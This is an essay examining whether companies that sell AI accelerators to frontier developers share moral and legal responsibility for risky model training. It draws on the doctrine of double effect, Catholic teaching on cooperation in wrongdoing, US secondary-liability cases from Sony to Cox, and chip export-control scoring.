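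A shop that sells graphics cards, like a bartender early in the evening when everyone looks sober, can't easily tell which customers will cause harm. A company that supplies accelerators to frontier AI developers knows its customers much better. It also easily meets Uniacke's second condition, because those developers can't train their models without accelerators.

It is less obvious that the chip company meets the first condition. The bartender can be almost sure that one of her customers will eventually drive drunk, while the company foresees only that a catastrophe might happen. If the chance is one in a thousand, it would be odd to say that the company foresees a catastrophe. But if frontier training carries such a risk, the company can be almost certain that its customer will expose other people to it. Exposing people to a serious risk without good reason is wrong even if no one is harmed,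 as when someone drives drunk and gets home safely. On this reading, the company meets both conditions, provided that the developer has no adequate justification for taking the risk.

### Walzer's requirement

In 1977 the political philosopher Michael Walzer added a demand to the doctrine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, people who cause harm as a side effect must try to minimise it, and must be willing to accept extra risk or give up some benefit to do so. The second pilot must therefore do more than wish the civilians weren't there. If he could aim better by flying lower, he should, even though the enemy's guns could then reach him more easily.

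Precautions usually cost a company money rather than putting its staff in danger. It might hire investigators, turn down doubtful orders, delay a shipment until a customer has answered its questions, or build restrictions into the chips. How much it must do depends on its circumstances and options, so a rich company with few rivals owes more than a struggling one with many. One per cent of Nvidia's revenue from a single quarter of 2026 would pay 3,800 investigators $300,000 each for a year. A company in that position would find it hard to claim that it couldn't afford to find out what its largest customers were doing.

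The seller has to bear the cost. If a company pays for its investigators by charging more for gaming cards, the gamers bear it instead. A company that refuses a risky order only when other buyers are waiting for the same chips does something useful but doesn't give up much.

The company also has to act before there is a rule that binds everyone. If it would lose orders to a less careful rival, that is a reason to ask for such a rule and perhaps to do less on its own. But Walzer's requirement applies to people at war even though their opponents may be less scrupulous. He asks people to give up only *some* benefit, so a company needn't bankrupt itself to slightly reduce a tiny risk. If the remaining risk is out of proportion to the good that the sale does, though, the fourth condition forbids the sale however much the company has spent on precautions.

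The laws of war contain a more detailed version of the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes rules that require armies to take all feasible precautions, to give civilians effective warning unless circumstances don't permit it, and to move civilians away from military targets where they can. It notes that philosophers who defend the second pilot never mention warning anyone. A chip seller can take precautions and warn people, for instance by telling the public or a regulator when one customer is about to receive an unusually large cluster. Nobody could move out of the way of a global catastrophe, so precautions and warnings would be the only protection.

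Whether a company accepts such costs is also some evidence of what it wants. A company that says it would deeply regret a catastrophe, but won't delay an order by a week to make one less likely, may be sincere but is not much troubled by the prospect.

### The servant and the ladder

Catholic theologians developed a separate doctrine for people who help others do wrong. One of their standard cases was a servant who holds a ladder, knowing that his master means to climb through a window and violate a young woman. Some moralists had excused the servant from mortal sin if he feared ill treatment, angry looks or dismissal for refusing. Pope Innocent XI condemned that excuse in 1679.

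In the following century Alphonsus Liguori, founder of the Redemptorist order, gave the doctrine its classic form. He distinguished *formal cooperation*, which is always wrong, from *material cooperation*, which means contributing to another person's bad action without intending it. Material cooperation is permissible if the helper's own act is good or neutral and the helper has a just reason. The reason must be stronger when the wrong is graver or the help is closer to it.

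Many writers say that a helper cooperates formally only if he shares the wrongdoer's intention. By that test, a chip company doesn't cooperate formally, since it doesn't share anyone's wish to do harm. But Kevin Flannery, in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, argues that Liguori meant something broader by formal cooperation. Liguori said that a servant who carries love letters to his master's mistress cooperates formally even if he does it only out of fear. As Flannery reads him, the servant's errand gets its whole point from what the master is trying to do.

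Flannery illustrates this with a hospital that performs abortions, which he believes are wrong. A receptionist who keeps visitors out of the operating room during every procedure is doing a job that makes sense whatever is happening inside, so his cooperation may be only material. A medical student who hands over the instruments cooperates formally, even if he objects to the operation and helps only because he is afraid of failing his internship.

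Dominic Farrell (2019), in *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?*, describes a car company executive who orders his staff to fit devices that cheat emissions tests. A subordinate who hates the idea but has the devices fitted because she fears for her job cooperates formally. The people in marketing, who go on selling the cars, cooperate only materially, because selling cars is a different activity from cheating the tests.

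On this account, a company that sells standard accelerators to a cloud provider resembles the receptionist. The sale makes sense whoever rents the chips. An engineer who adjusts a chip's memory and links to suit one developer's next training run is closer to the medical student, because his work gets its point from that run. If the training is wrong, the engineer's employer would be cooperating formally, and no amount of benign use elsewhere could justify it. (Nvidia's work with Anthropic is harder to place, since it also concerns running finished models for customers.)

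This conclusion is severe, and the distinction behind it is unclear. Flannery points out that Liguori thought it intrinsically wrong to carry even small gifts of food to a prostitute, but called opening a strongbox for a thief "truly indifferent". It is hard to see what principle separates the two cases. Anyone who uses the distinction to condemn a chip designer can therefore expect a dispute about which side of it the designer's work falls on.

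The doctrine of cooperation also requires a wrongdoer. NCBC's *Principle of Cooperation in Evil*, a teaching document on Catholic bioethics, says that the main actor needn't think he is doing wrong, so a frontier developer's good conscience wouldn't be enough to clear its suppliers. But if the developer is justified in training its model, the chip company isn't helping anyone do wrong, and the doctrine doesn't apply. Double effect still can, because it also covers harm that is nobody's fault.

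### Merchants

In *Living a Christian Life*, Germain Grisez considers a gun shop owner who learns that one of his regular customers is a contract killer who uses guns and ammunition from the shop. Grisez says that an owner who keeps selling to the killer simply for profit cooperates only materially in the murders, but is hardly justified in doing so. Grisez doesn't mention the hunters and target shooters who use the same shop, so their number plays no part in his judgment.

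He suggests several questions for less obvious cases. Is there an acceptable alternative to both helping and simply refusing? How bad is the harm, how likely is it, and who will suffer it? What would be lost by refusing, and would refusing prevent the wrong? The helper should then apply the Golden Rule by judging as though he might be one of the people who will suffer, a position from which profit seems a much less persuasive reason to help.

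Grisez also warns that material cooperation tends to turn into formal cooperation, because people who help a wrongdoer get to know him and begin to hope that he succeeds. One of his three kinds of formal cooperation covers this. A building inspector who takes bribes to approve bad work doesn't want the buildings to be bad, but he needs the fraud to succeed so that nobody discovers the bribes. A chip company that lends money to a frontier developer, or buys a share in it, also gives itself a reason to hope that the developer's training succeeds. If the training is reckless, that stake makes the company's cooperation worse, even though the chips are the same as in a cash sale.

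Grisez's gun shop is an easy case because the customer is a murderer. Gun makers are harder to judge because they sell to dealers and may never hear of the murderer. John Noonan, a theologian and former federal judge, chose gun makers as one of his two subjects when he lectured on cooperation in 2000, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2021).

### How far away the seller stands

Material cooperation is easier to justify when it is *remote* than when it is *proximate*. The encyclopedia entry *Sin, Cooperation in* gives the example of a sinful operation, in which the anaesthetist's help is proximate and that of a nurse who prepares the instruments is remote. Flannery's student does something similar to the nurse, but his help seems harder to justify. A chip company would like to cite the number of steps between itself and any harm. It may sell to a server maker, which sells to a cloud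 company, which rents to a developer, whose model somebody then misuses.

Farrell thinks counting the steps between an act and its result works only when the links are accidental. If you light a candle to read by and a stranger uses it to light his stove, what he does with the flame isn't part of your plan. But an architect who never touches a brick contributes more to the house than the hammers do, because everyone on the site is carrying out his design.

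The developer of a frontier model decides what to build, but the chip maker designed and sold the chips partly for training, so the training isn't an accidental result of the sale. The server maker and the cloud company pass the chips along to a use the chip maker had in mind, so their involvement does little to distance the chip maker from the training. The steps between the training and a later harm do more to distance the chip maker from that harm, particularly if it depends on a criminal whom nobody could have predicted.

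Theologians also recommend keeping material cooperation as far as possible from the wrongdoer's act, according to Health Progress, an American Catholic health-care journal. A chip company that starts by selling through distributors and ends by designing chips with a developer's engineers has moved closer to what the developer does. The change may be good business and may make the company better informed about the risks, but the company now needs a stronger reason for each sale than it did before.

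### Barrera on markets

In *Market Complicity and Christian Ethics*, Albino Barrera recalls that John Chrysostom told his congregation to avoid trades that produced useless luxuries or corrupted people, and that John Wesley told his to earn all they could without harming their neighbours' health or livelihoods. Barrera thinks modern markets have made the problem of harmful trade much bigger. People who invest in tobacco shares profit from early deaths in countries they may never visit. Farmers who feed their chickens antibiotics help to breed resistant bacteria, although no single farm makes much difference.

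He divides market complicity into two kinds. *Hard* complicity is direct and unjustifiable involvement in harm, as when someone profits from a wrong that he makes possible. *Soft* complicity comes from harms that add up across a market and that nobody could easily avoid. People aren't to blame for soft complicity as such, but they have a duty to repair some of the damage.

To explain why tiny contributions count, Barrera borrows from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. Kutz argued that an airman who took part in the bombing of Dresden shares responsibility for it, even if the raid would have gone the same way without him, because he meant to take part. Barrera argues that although buyers and sellers don't plan their actions together, as participants in a raid do, they intend to profit from the market and keep it going, and they know roughly how it works.

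Farrell objects that this makes everybody responsible for almost everything. A careful borrower and a reckless one would share the blame for a collapsing currency. He thinks people are responsible only for harms they can foresee and avoid, and that a shopper can't investigate the conditions behind every item in her basket.

Farrell is surely right about gamers. Someone who buys a graphics card sends a little money to a company that also supplies frontier developers, and on Barrera's view she might acquire a small duty to do something about it. But she can't foresee what her money will pay for, and her purchase makes no noticeable difference. The dispute hardly matters for the company, because the company can foresee the training and turn down the order. Barrera would probably call the sale hard complicity if the training is wrong, and Farrell would say the company had a duty not to sell the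 chips.

### Intending something very close to the harm

Critics of double effect have long complained that people can deny intending almost anything by describing their plans narrowly enough. In Shelly Kagan's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man shoves a soldier on top of a live grenade to protect everyone else. He might say that he intended only to muffle the blast and that the soldier's death was a side effect. Nobody would accept this, because the death is too close to what he intended to count as a side effect. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*, and they haven't agreed on how close a harm must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too.

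I don't think the same argument works against a chip company that intends its customers to train powerful models. A critic could say that if a model that can design medicines can also design poisons, perhaps anyone who intends the ability also intends the danger. But a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is almost certain to die, whereas developers have trained many powerful models without a catastrophe. So a company could intend the ability without intending a disaster, even if the ability is hard to separate from the *risk* of one.

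The philosopher Warren Quinn's answer to the problem also favours the company. He suggested asking whether someone deliberately involves the victims in order to gain something from their involvement, as the man does when he uses the soldier's body. A chip company doesn't use the people whom a catastrophe would kill, since it could sell its chips just as well if they weren't there.

Another reason to be cautious about saying that a company "intends" the harm its customers do is that disapproval can affect judgments of intention. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a driver who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. People who would say that he intended the workman's death may deny that he would have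 intended it if he had been saving five other workmen, although the death plays the same role in both plans. Similarly, someone who already dislikes chip companies may see a bad intention in a sale where others see only a side effect.

### Whether intentions matter at all

Other critics doubt that an intention can make an act permissible or impermissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs. She thought it would be very strange to tell him to examine his intentions, because he needs to know what the bombs will hit and why that matters. T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that a bad intention shows a flaw in a person's reasoning but doesn't usually make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

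Suppose two companies each ship fifty thousand identical accelerators to the same developer. One wants revenue. The other has an owner who secretly hopes that AI will replace humanity. The second owner is a much worse person, but it would be odd for a government to let the first shipment through and stop the second if the chips, the buyer and the risk were all the same. (It might reasonably watch the second owner more closely, since he is likely to do something worse next time.)

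If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the company's claim that it never intended any harm bears only on its character, not on whether the sale was permissible. Likewise, a critic who says that Nvidia "only cares about money" may have found a fault in its motives, but he hasn't shown that a particular sale was wrong.

A defender of double effect can reply that intentions do seem to matter in the case of the two bombers, and many people find that intuition hard to give up. For chip sales, however, defenders and critics of the doctrine reason in almost the same way. The company easily meets the second and third conditions, so defenders must also weigh the good against the risk and ask what precautions the company took. Some critics say this is true of double effect generally, and that its verdicts always rest on such considerations even when people attribute them to intention.

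### When somebody else chooses

A chip company can also argue that the developer freely chose to train a model, and that this choice breaks the causal chain between the sale and any harm. Farrell takes an example from Barrera's discussion of the law of negligence, in which a careless smoker drops a lit cigarette into a bin full of paper and somebody else, mistaking paraffin for water, throws it on the flames. The house burns down. Barrera thinks the smoker is no longer the cause. Farrell thinks the smoker is still responsible, because he did not dispose of the cigarette carefully.

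Farrell's view seems right when the first person should have expected the later choice. Returning to his candle example, he says that if you see a stranger taking your flame to light a stick of dynamite near other people, you have a duty to stop him, even though you lit the candle only to read by. The stranger is completely free, but your duty doesn't depend on that.

Someone else's later choice can still reduce the seller's responsibility. If thieves tunnel into a well-guarded warehouse and build a training cluster from the stolen chips, the company bears less responsibility because it didn't give them the chips and couldn't reasonably have foreseen the theft. An ordinary sale to a frontier developer is quite different, because the developer buys the chips openly and then does what it said it would do.

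The chip company can't defend the argument by blaming only the last person who makes a free choice. Under that rule, the company could blame the developer, and the developer could blame whoever misused its model. If a model caused a disaster that nobody had told it to cause, the developer might be the last to have made a free choice. It would then bear all the blame, even though the chip company had foreseen the same risk and sold it the chips.

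The rule would also have excused the servant who held the ladder, because his master climbed it freely. A doctrine of cooperation is needed only because the master's free choice is not enough to excuse the servant.

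## What the law asks of sellers of products with lawful uses

Judges have had to decide much the same question as the theologians, usually about merchants rather than servants. American lawyers call liability for a wrong that somebody else commits *secondary liability*. Sellers have won copyright cases with a defence very like the benign-use one, but they have sometimes lost criminal cases even though their product was legal and they had plenty of honest customers.

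### The Betamax

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a machine that let people record television programmes at home. They wanted money from Sony and an order to stop it making and selling the machine, but asked for nothing from the people who did the recording. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

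Both sides had surveyed owners and found that most used the machine mainly for *time-shifting*, which meant recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. Many also kept libraries of tapes. Sony sold through shops and had no contact with users after the sale. The trial judge assumed that Sony knew, or should have known, that some users would record copyrighted programmes. Sony's instruction booklet warned that this might be illegal.

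The Copyright Act had no rule on whether a seller in this position was liable, so Justice John Paul Stevens borrowed one from patent law. Someone who knowingly sells a part made especially for infringing a patent is liable under the Patent Act, but someone who sells a *staple article*, an ordinary commercial good with substantial other uses, is not. The trial judge had given typewriters, cameras and photocopiers as examples of staples.

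The patent rule exists because a patent covers only the invention. Suppose someone patents a way of curing ham that needs a lot of salt. If she could sue every salt merchant whose customers copied her method, she would have something close to a monopoly in salt, which she didn't invent. Stevens thought the studios were asking for the same kind of power over video recorders. He held that selling copying equipment doesn't make a company liable if the equipment is widely used for legitimate purposes. He then went further, saying that the equipment "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

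He had a good reason not to require that *most* uses be lawful. Universal and Disney owned well under 10% of what was on television, and many other owners were happy for people to tape their programmes. Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day, told the court that home taping was a real service to them. The sports leagues didn't object. An educational station in Los Angeles listed 107 programmes in its guide and allowed at least some home taping of 62 of them. If the studios could take the Betamax off the market, they would be deciding for Rogers and his viewers as well as for themselves. That would be equally unfair whether those viewers were a fifth of Betamax users or four-fifths.

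So Stevens was mainly protecting people who weren't in court. In a footnote, he also noted that under trademark law, a manufacturer can be liable if it keeps supplying a particular merchant who it knows is passing the goods off as another brand. Sony, he wrote, wasn't supplying "identified individuals" whom it knew to be infringing repeatedly.

### Grokster and the Napster users

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people share files directly between their computers. Users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software, and a statistician working for the film studios and record companies estimated that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. An appeals court still ruled for the two companies, because people could also use the software to share files lawfully, such as Shakespeare's works or albums by bands that welcomed free copying,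 and because the companies couldn't see which files people were exchanging.

In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, whatever lawful uses the product has. Lawyers call this *inducement*. Justice David Souter explained that the Betamax rule stops courts from presuming bad intent just because people can misuse a product, but courts may still consider evidence of actual intent.

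There was a lot of evidence. Both companies had tried to attract users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. StreamCast drafted an advertisement asking where those users went "when the lights went off at Napster", and its chief technology officer said the goal was to get sued because that was the best way to get into the news. Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files, and StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of people it suspected of monitoring infringement. Both companies made their money from advertising, so they earned more when people copied more.

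Souter wrote that without other evidence of intent, a court couldn't hold a company liable merely for failing to build a filter. It also couldn't infer an unlawful purpose from the advertising income alone. Knowing that customers infringe wouldn't be enough either, nor would giving them technical support or updates. Souter based his view of the companies on the whole record of what they had said and done. He called their unlawful objective "unmistakable" and sent the case back to the lower courts.

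### How much lawful use is substantial

The studios had also asked the justices to quantify "substantial", so that a product used mainly for infringement would fail the test. Souter left that question for a later case, and six other justices split three to three on it in two separate opinions.

Justice Stephen Breyer thought Grokster's software passed the Betamax test. The studios' own expert had classed 75% of the files as infringing and another 15% as probably infringing, which left about 10%. According to Breyer, only about 9% of the video recordings in the Betamax case were of programmes whose owners had consented. He saw no reason to treat 9% as substantial in 1984 but not 10% in 2005.

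Breyer admitted that 10% lawful use might be too little if that share were never going to rise. But Stevens had written that a product need only be "capable" of substantial lawful uses, so Breyer looked at uses that were likely to grow, such as sharing research data, old films and digital photographs. He wanted the prospect of such uses to be plausible, so a descrambler, which unlocks television channels that people haven't paid for, wouldn't pass just because somebody could imagine an innocent use for it.

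Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the evidence of lawful use was thin and mostly anecdotal. One film archivist had declared that he welcomed people sharing his films through Grokster, but when lawyers questioned him, he said he had no understanding of what Grokster was. Ginsburg also pointed out that even a large number of lawful copies is weak evidence, because it might be a small share of the total. She criticized the lower courts for blurring the uses of the companies' software with the uses of file-sharing technology in general.

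Breyer's 9% is questionable because it counts only the recordings that copyright owners had agreed to. The Court had also held in 1984 that time-shifting at home was lawful without their agreement, and in the studios' own survey, about three-quarters of Betamax owners used their machines for time-shifting at least half the time. If those recordings count, most uses of the Betamax were probably lawful, and the precedent is little help in judging products with a lawful share of only a tenth. With chips too, the share depends on what people choose to count.

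Ginsburg's complaint about confusing a product with a technology also applies to chip companies. A company that defends selling a training cluster by describing what people do with GPUs is citing the uses of other products, most of which it sold to other customers.

### Cox and the 163,148 notices

The Court returned to the subject on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Sony, by then a major owner of music copyrights, was on the copyright holders' side. According to the opinions, reproduced by FindLaw, Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address used to infringe copyright.

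Cox responded to infringement notices with emails, then suspensions, and after 13 notices it could cut a subscriber off permanently. The record companies said it had done this to 32 subscribers, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement the notices identified. A jury found against Cox and awarded the record companies $1 billion.

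The justices voted unanimously to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement, and that a plaintiff can prove this in only two ways. It can show that the provider induced infringement, as Grokster did, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Internet access has many lawful uses. A provider is not liable merely because it keeps serving a customer it knows will infringe.

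This goes beyond what Sony needed to win in 1984, because Cox had a list of infringing customers' addresses, while Sony didn't know which of its customers were building libraries of stolen films. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that before the Cox ruling, lower courts had held companies liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads the new opinion as apparently rejecting that test. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accuse Justice Thomas of misdescribing earlier cases and distorting the ordinary meaning of "intent".

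Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's rule. She wrote that the rule lets a provider sell a connection to every infringer who wants one "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement". She would have applied the older law of aiding and abetting, which covers people who help someone do wrong and intend that person to succeed.

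For this purpose the law can treat a person as intending whatever she knows is certain, or almost certain, to follow from her act. In Sotomayor's example, someone gives another person a gun, knowing for certain that he will shoot somebody with it. A court could find that the giver intentionally helped with the shooting even if she didn't want anyone to be shot. Sotomayor thought Cox was different, according to FindLaw's text, because a notice identified the connection somebody had used, but not the person who had used it. It might have been a teenager, a guest or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served a hospital, a university residence or a smaller internet company with thousands of its own customers.

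### Sugar, morphine and telephone messages

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up at illegal stills around Utica, New York, and prosecutors charged them with joining the distillers' conspiracy. The appeals judge Learned Hand reversed the convictions, reasoning that a seller doesn't join a crime merely by knowing what the buyer plans to do. He thought the seller must make the venture his own in some way and have a stake in its outcome. The Supreme Court agreed with the result on the narrower ground that prosecutors hadn't shown the sellers knew about any conspiracy.

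Three years later a seller lost. *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943) concerned a drug company that sold morphine by post to doctors, quite legally. One of them was Dr Tate, who practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people and was supplying addicts. The federal Bureau of Narcotics had told the company that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By the end it was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. At the upper figure, that is

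6,000 × 2 ÷ 30 = 400

quarter-grain doses a day, so he was getting an ordinary doctor's yearly supply every morning. The company had also encouraged large orders with discounts. The Court held that a jury could infer from all this that the company knew what Tate was doing and meant to help him.

Justice Wiley Rutledge explained why the sugar sellers had gone free and the drug company hadn't. Anyone can put almost any good to an illegal use, but some goods are much better suited to it than others, and the law already restricted morphine for that reason. A large order for sugar might come from a bakery, but Tate's morphine orders had no innocent explanation. The company also sold to honest doctors, but those sales didn't explain Tate's orders.

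*People v. Lauria* (1967), from a California appeals court, sorted these ideas into a list. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court said that a jury may infer from a supplier's knowledge that he intends to help if

- he has a stake in the illegal business, for instance because he charges those customers more,
- his product has no legitimate use, or
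- the customer buys far more than any lawful activity could need, or illegal customers make up a large part of the supplier's trade.

None of this was true of Lauria, who charged everyone the same and had no unusual amount of business with prostitutes, so he escaped trial.

The share of benign uses is on this list, but only as evidence of what the supplier wants. If nine-tenths of Lauria's customers had been prostitutes, we would suspect that he had set up the business for them. But a small share of criminal customers doesn't clear a supplier, because he can still have a stake in one customer's crimes or sell that customer an absurdly large quantity.

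### A nightclub and a border

In 2017 a gunman from the terrorist group Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Thomas wrote that an aider must take part in a wrong "consciously and culpably", so as to help it succeed. The platforms had treated Islamic State like any of their billion other users, and the relatives had not shown any particular link between the platforms' services and the attack.

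But Thomas left room for a different kind of case, citing the morphine company as an example. Someone who provides routine services in an unusual way, or sells very dangerous goods to a terrorist group, might be liable for a foreseeable attack.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they kept supplying certain dealers they knew were selling to traffickers who armed the drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan, again for a unanimous Court, held that this wasn't enough to show aiding and abetting. Mexico hadn't identified particular crimes that the makers had helped with. The makers mostly sold to wholesalers, who sold to dealers, and they treated bad dealers no better than good ones. In a passage that Sotomayor quotes in the Cox case, Kagan wrote that "routine and general activity" that only sometimes assists a crime is unlikely to count as aiding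 and abetting.

The recent decisions therefore all favour suppliers who deal with everyone on the same terms. In another, from June 2026, the justices declined to hold makers of generic drugs liable for pharmacists' decisions about their products, according to coverage listed in SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

### Two chip sellers

A chip company sued over a customer's frontier training would probably win before a court got to any of these tests. Secondary liability needs somebody else to have broken the law, and training a frontier model isn't generally illegal, however risky it may be. (Victims could also sue the company for its own negligence, but that is a different claim.)

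To see how the tests would work, suppose the United States made it a crime to train a model above a certain size without a safety licence. A laboratory starts training such a model, and everyone in the industry knows it has no licence. One company sold the laboratory chips from a general catalogue through a distributor, while another worked with the laboratory's engineers to design a chip for that training run.

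| Test | Catalogue seller | Company that designed for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product have substantial lawful uses? (*Sony*, and "tailored" in *Cox*) | Yes, so probably not liable | Probably yes, so probably not liable |
| Did the seller encourage the offence? (*Grokster*) | Only if it advertised the chips for unlicensed training | Quite possibly, depending on its emails and design documents |
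| Do the sales suggest that it meant to help? (*Direct Sales*, *Lauria*) | Only if the order was extraordinary or the terms were special | Probably, if it knew about the missing licence |
| Did it knowingly help a particular offender with a particular offence? (*Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson*) | Hard to show, because of the distributor | Much easier to show |

The chip in the top row is made for one laboratory, but it isn't "tailored" in Thomas's sense, because he used the word for products that have no substantial lawful use. The laboratory could also use the chip to run finished models or to train smaller ones that need no licence, and it could sell the chips to somebody else. Almost any chip with a use besides breaking the law would pass. In copyright law, then, co-designing a chip would matter mainly as evidence of inducement.

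Even there the company could reply that engineers at chip firms routinely help customers, and Souter said that ordinary technical support proves nothing by itself. The reply would fail if the plaintiffs found a message about getting the memory ready in time for the unlicensed run in March. The company's position would be even weaker if it owned shares in the laboratory or had guaranteed its leases, since Hand and the California judges both treated a stake in the buyer's venture as a sign that the seller had joined it.

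The catalogue seller isn't always safe either. If an unlicensed laboratory with 50 employees ordered 100,000 accelerators directly and the seller gave it a volume discount, the seller would start to look like Dr Tate's supplier. It could try to show that the laboratory had enough lawful work to keep the chips busy. Unlike a large developer with millions of paying users, a laboratory with no product could not easily show this.

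The offence in this example is training without a licence, which helps the plaintiffs a good deal because the designing company would be practically certain that the offence would happen. Sotomayor's gun example requires that kind of knowledge. The plaintiffs would lose if they had to show that the company was practically certain of a *catastrophe*. The law of aiding and abetting is poorly suited to a helper who knows only that there is, say, a one in a thousand chance of enormous harm, unless lawmakers have already made it an offence to take that chance.

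### Why judges hold back

A chip company might like to treat the Betamax rule as a moral standard as well as a legal one. One merit of the rule is its clarity, which Breyer praised in the Grokster case. Inventors can know before they sell a product whether they might have to pay for what customers do with it. The damages can be ruinous. A court can award copyright owners between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, so a small company whose customers copied 10,000 songs could owe between $7.5 million and $300 million.

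Breyer also thought judges were badly placed to assess new technology. The studios told the Court that Grokster could easily filter out infringing files. Grokster said filtering would be difficult and inefficient, and several apparently disinterested computer scientists agreed. Under the Betamax rule, a judge doesn't necessarily have to decide who is right, and she doesn't have to guess how people will use a product in ten years. The justices who decided the Betamax case in 1984 didn't mention the video rental business, which later grew up around machines like Sony's.

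These are reasons for judges to hold back, though, and most of them don't apply to the company. A chip maker's engineers know, without calling expert witnesses, what their product does and what their largest customers have asked for. The company can also act on mere suspicion, by asking another question or holding an order for a month, whereas a court that did so would commit an injustice. PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels* reports that Cox said after its victory that internet providers "are not copyright police". That is a fair point about who should enforce the law, but a business that isn't responsible for enforcement should still refuse some sales, just as a bartender should stop serving a drunk man with car keys.

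Sony's case was also about whether anyone could have the product, because the studios wanted an order that would have denied the Betamax to everybody, including people who used it to record Fred Rogers's program. Stevens's best argument was about those people, and it loses its force when a company can refuse one buyer without affecting the others.

### Harm that money can repair

Society can tolerate a generous rule for sellers in copyright cases because the rule's mistakes do little harm, and the financial losses they cause can be repaid. At trial, Universal and Disney admitted that the Betamax had not yet done their copyrights any actual harm. If the Court had been wrong about future harm, the studios would have lost some income, and Congress could have changed the law. The studios could also have sued the people who did the copying, as record companies later did.

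If frontier training carries a catastrophic risk, mistakes about it could do far more harm. Courts usually make someone pay after harm has happened, which also gives other companies a reason to be careful. But a company can't pay more than it has. Nvidia's entire revenue from the record quarter that ended in October 2026 would come to about $14 for each person on Earth. A company that would lose everything in either case has the same financial reason to avoid a disaster that ruins a city as one that ruins a continent, so the threat of lawsuits won't make it careful enough about the larger one.

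### Not liable and not wrong

A person can also act wrongly without being legally liable. In most American states, an adult who watches a stranger's child drown in a shallow pool breaks no law, though almost everyone would think he acted wrongly. Lawmakers leave many wrongs unpunished because they are hard to prove, because people need to know in advance what they may do, or because state punishment would do more harm than good.

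The gun makers' case shows how much legal liability can differ from moral responsibility. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because a 2005 law shields gun makers from most lawsuits over what criminals do with their guns. That law changed what victims could claim, but it can't have made it morally better to keep supplying a dealer who arms a cartel. Likewise, Congress could amend the Copyright Act if it dislikes the result in Cox's case, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but that wouldn't make what Cox did with its 163,148 notices any worse.

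A company can fairly say that it obeyed the law and that people should be able to rely on the law. This is a good reason not to fine the company, but it doesn't adequately explain why the company made the sale, particularly if it also lobbied for the law.

The criminal cases are a better moral guide than the copyright ones because the judges considered how bad the buyer's plans were. In Lauria's case the crime was a misdemeanour, and the court held that merely knowing about it wasn't enough to put him on trial. But the judges said his knowledge alone might have been enough if his customers had been using the telephone to collect ransoms or distribute heroin. They thought the same could be true of someone who sells a product as ordinary as petrol to a man he knows is making firebombs for terrorists.

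## Judging the product or judging the customer

In the judges' example of the firebomb maker, the problem was the customer, since petrol is an ordinary product. Anyone deciding whether to allow a sale can assess the kind of good (*product-level assessment*) or who is buying it and what they will do with it (*customer-level assessment*). The benign-use defence is a product-level argument because it describes what people in general do with GPUs. US rules on AI chips use both methods, and in November 2026 they shifted substantially towards customer-level assessment.

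### Scoring a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Since 2023 it has scored each chip by its *total processing performance*, or TPP, which is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so it scores 2,000 × 8 = 16,000.

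According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), a chip falls into the stricter of two controlled groups if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a *performance density* (its score divided by its area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test stops companies from getting round the limit by combining many small chips.

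Export controls are looser for gaming chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the controls don't apply to a chip that scores below 4,800 and wasn't designed or marketed for data centres. For faster consumer chips, the same rule let exporters notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for an objection.

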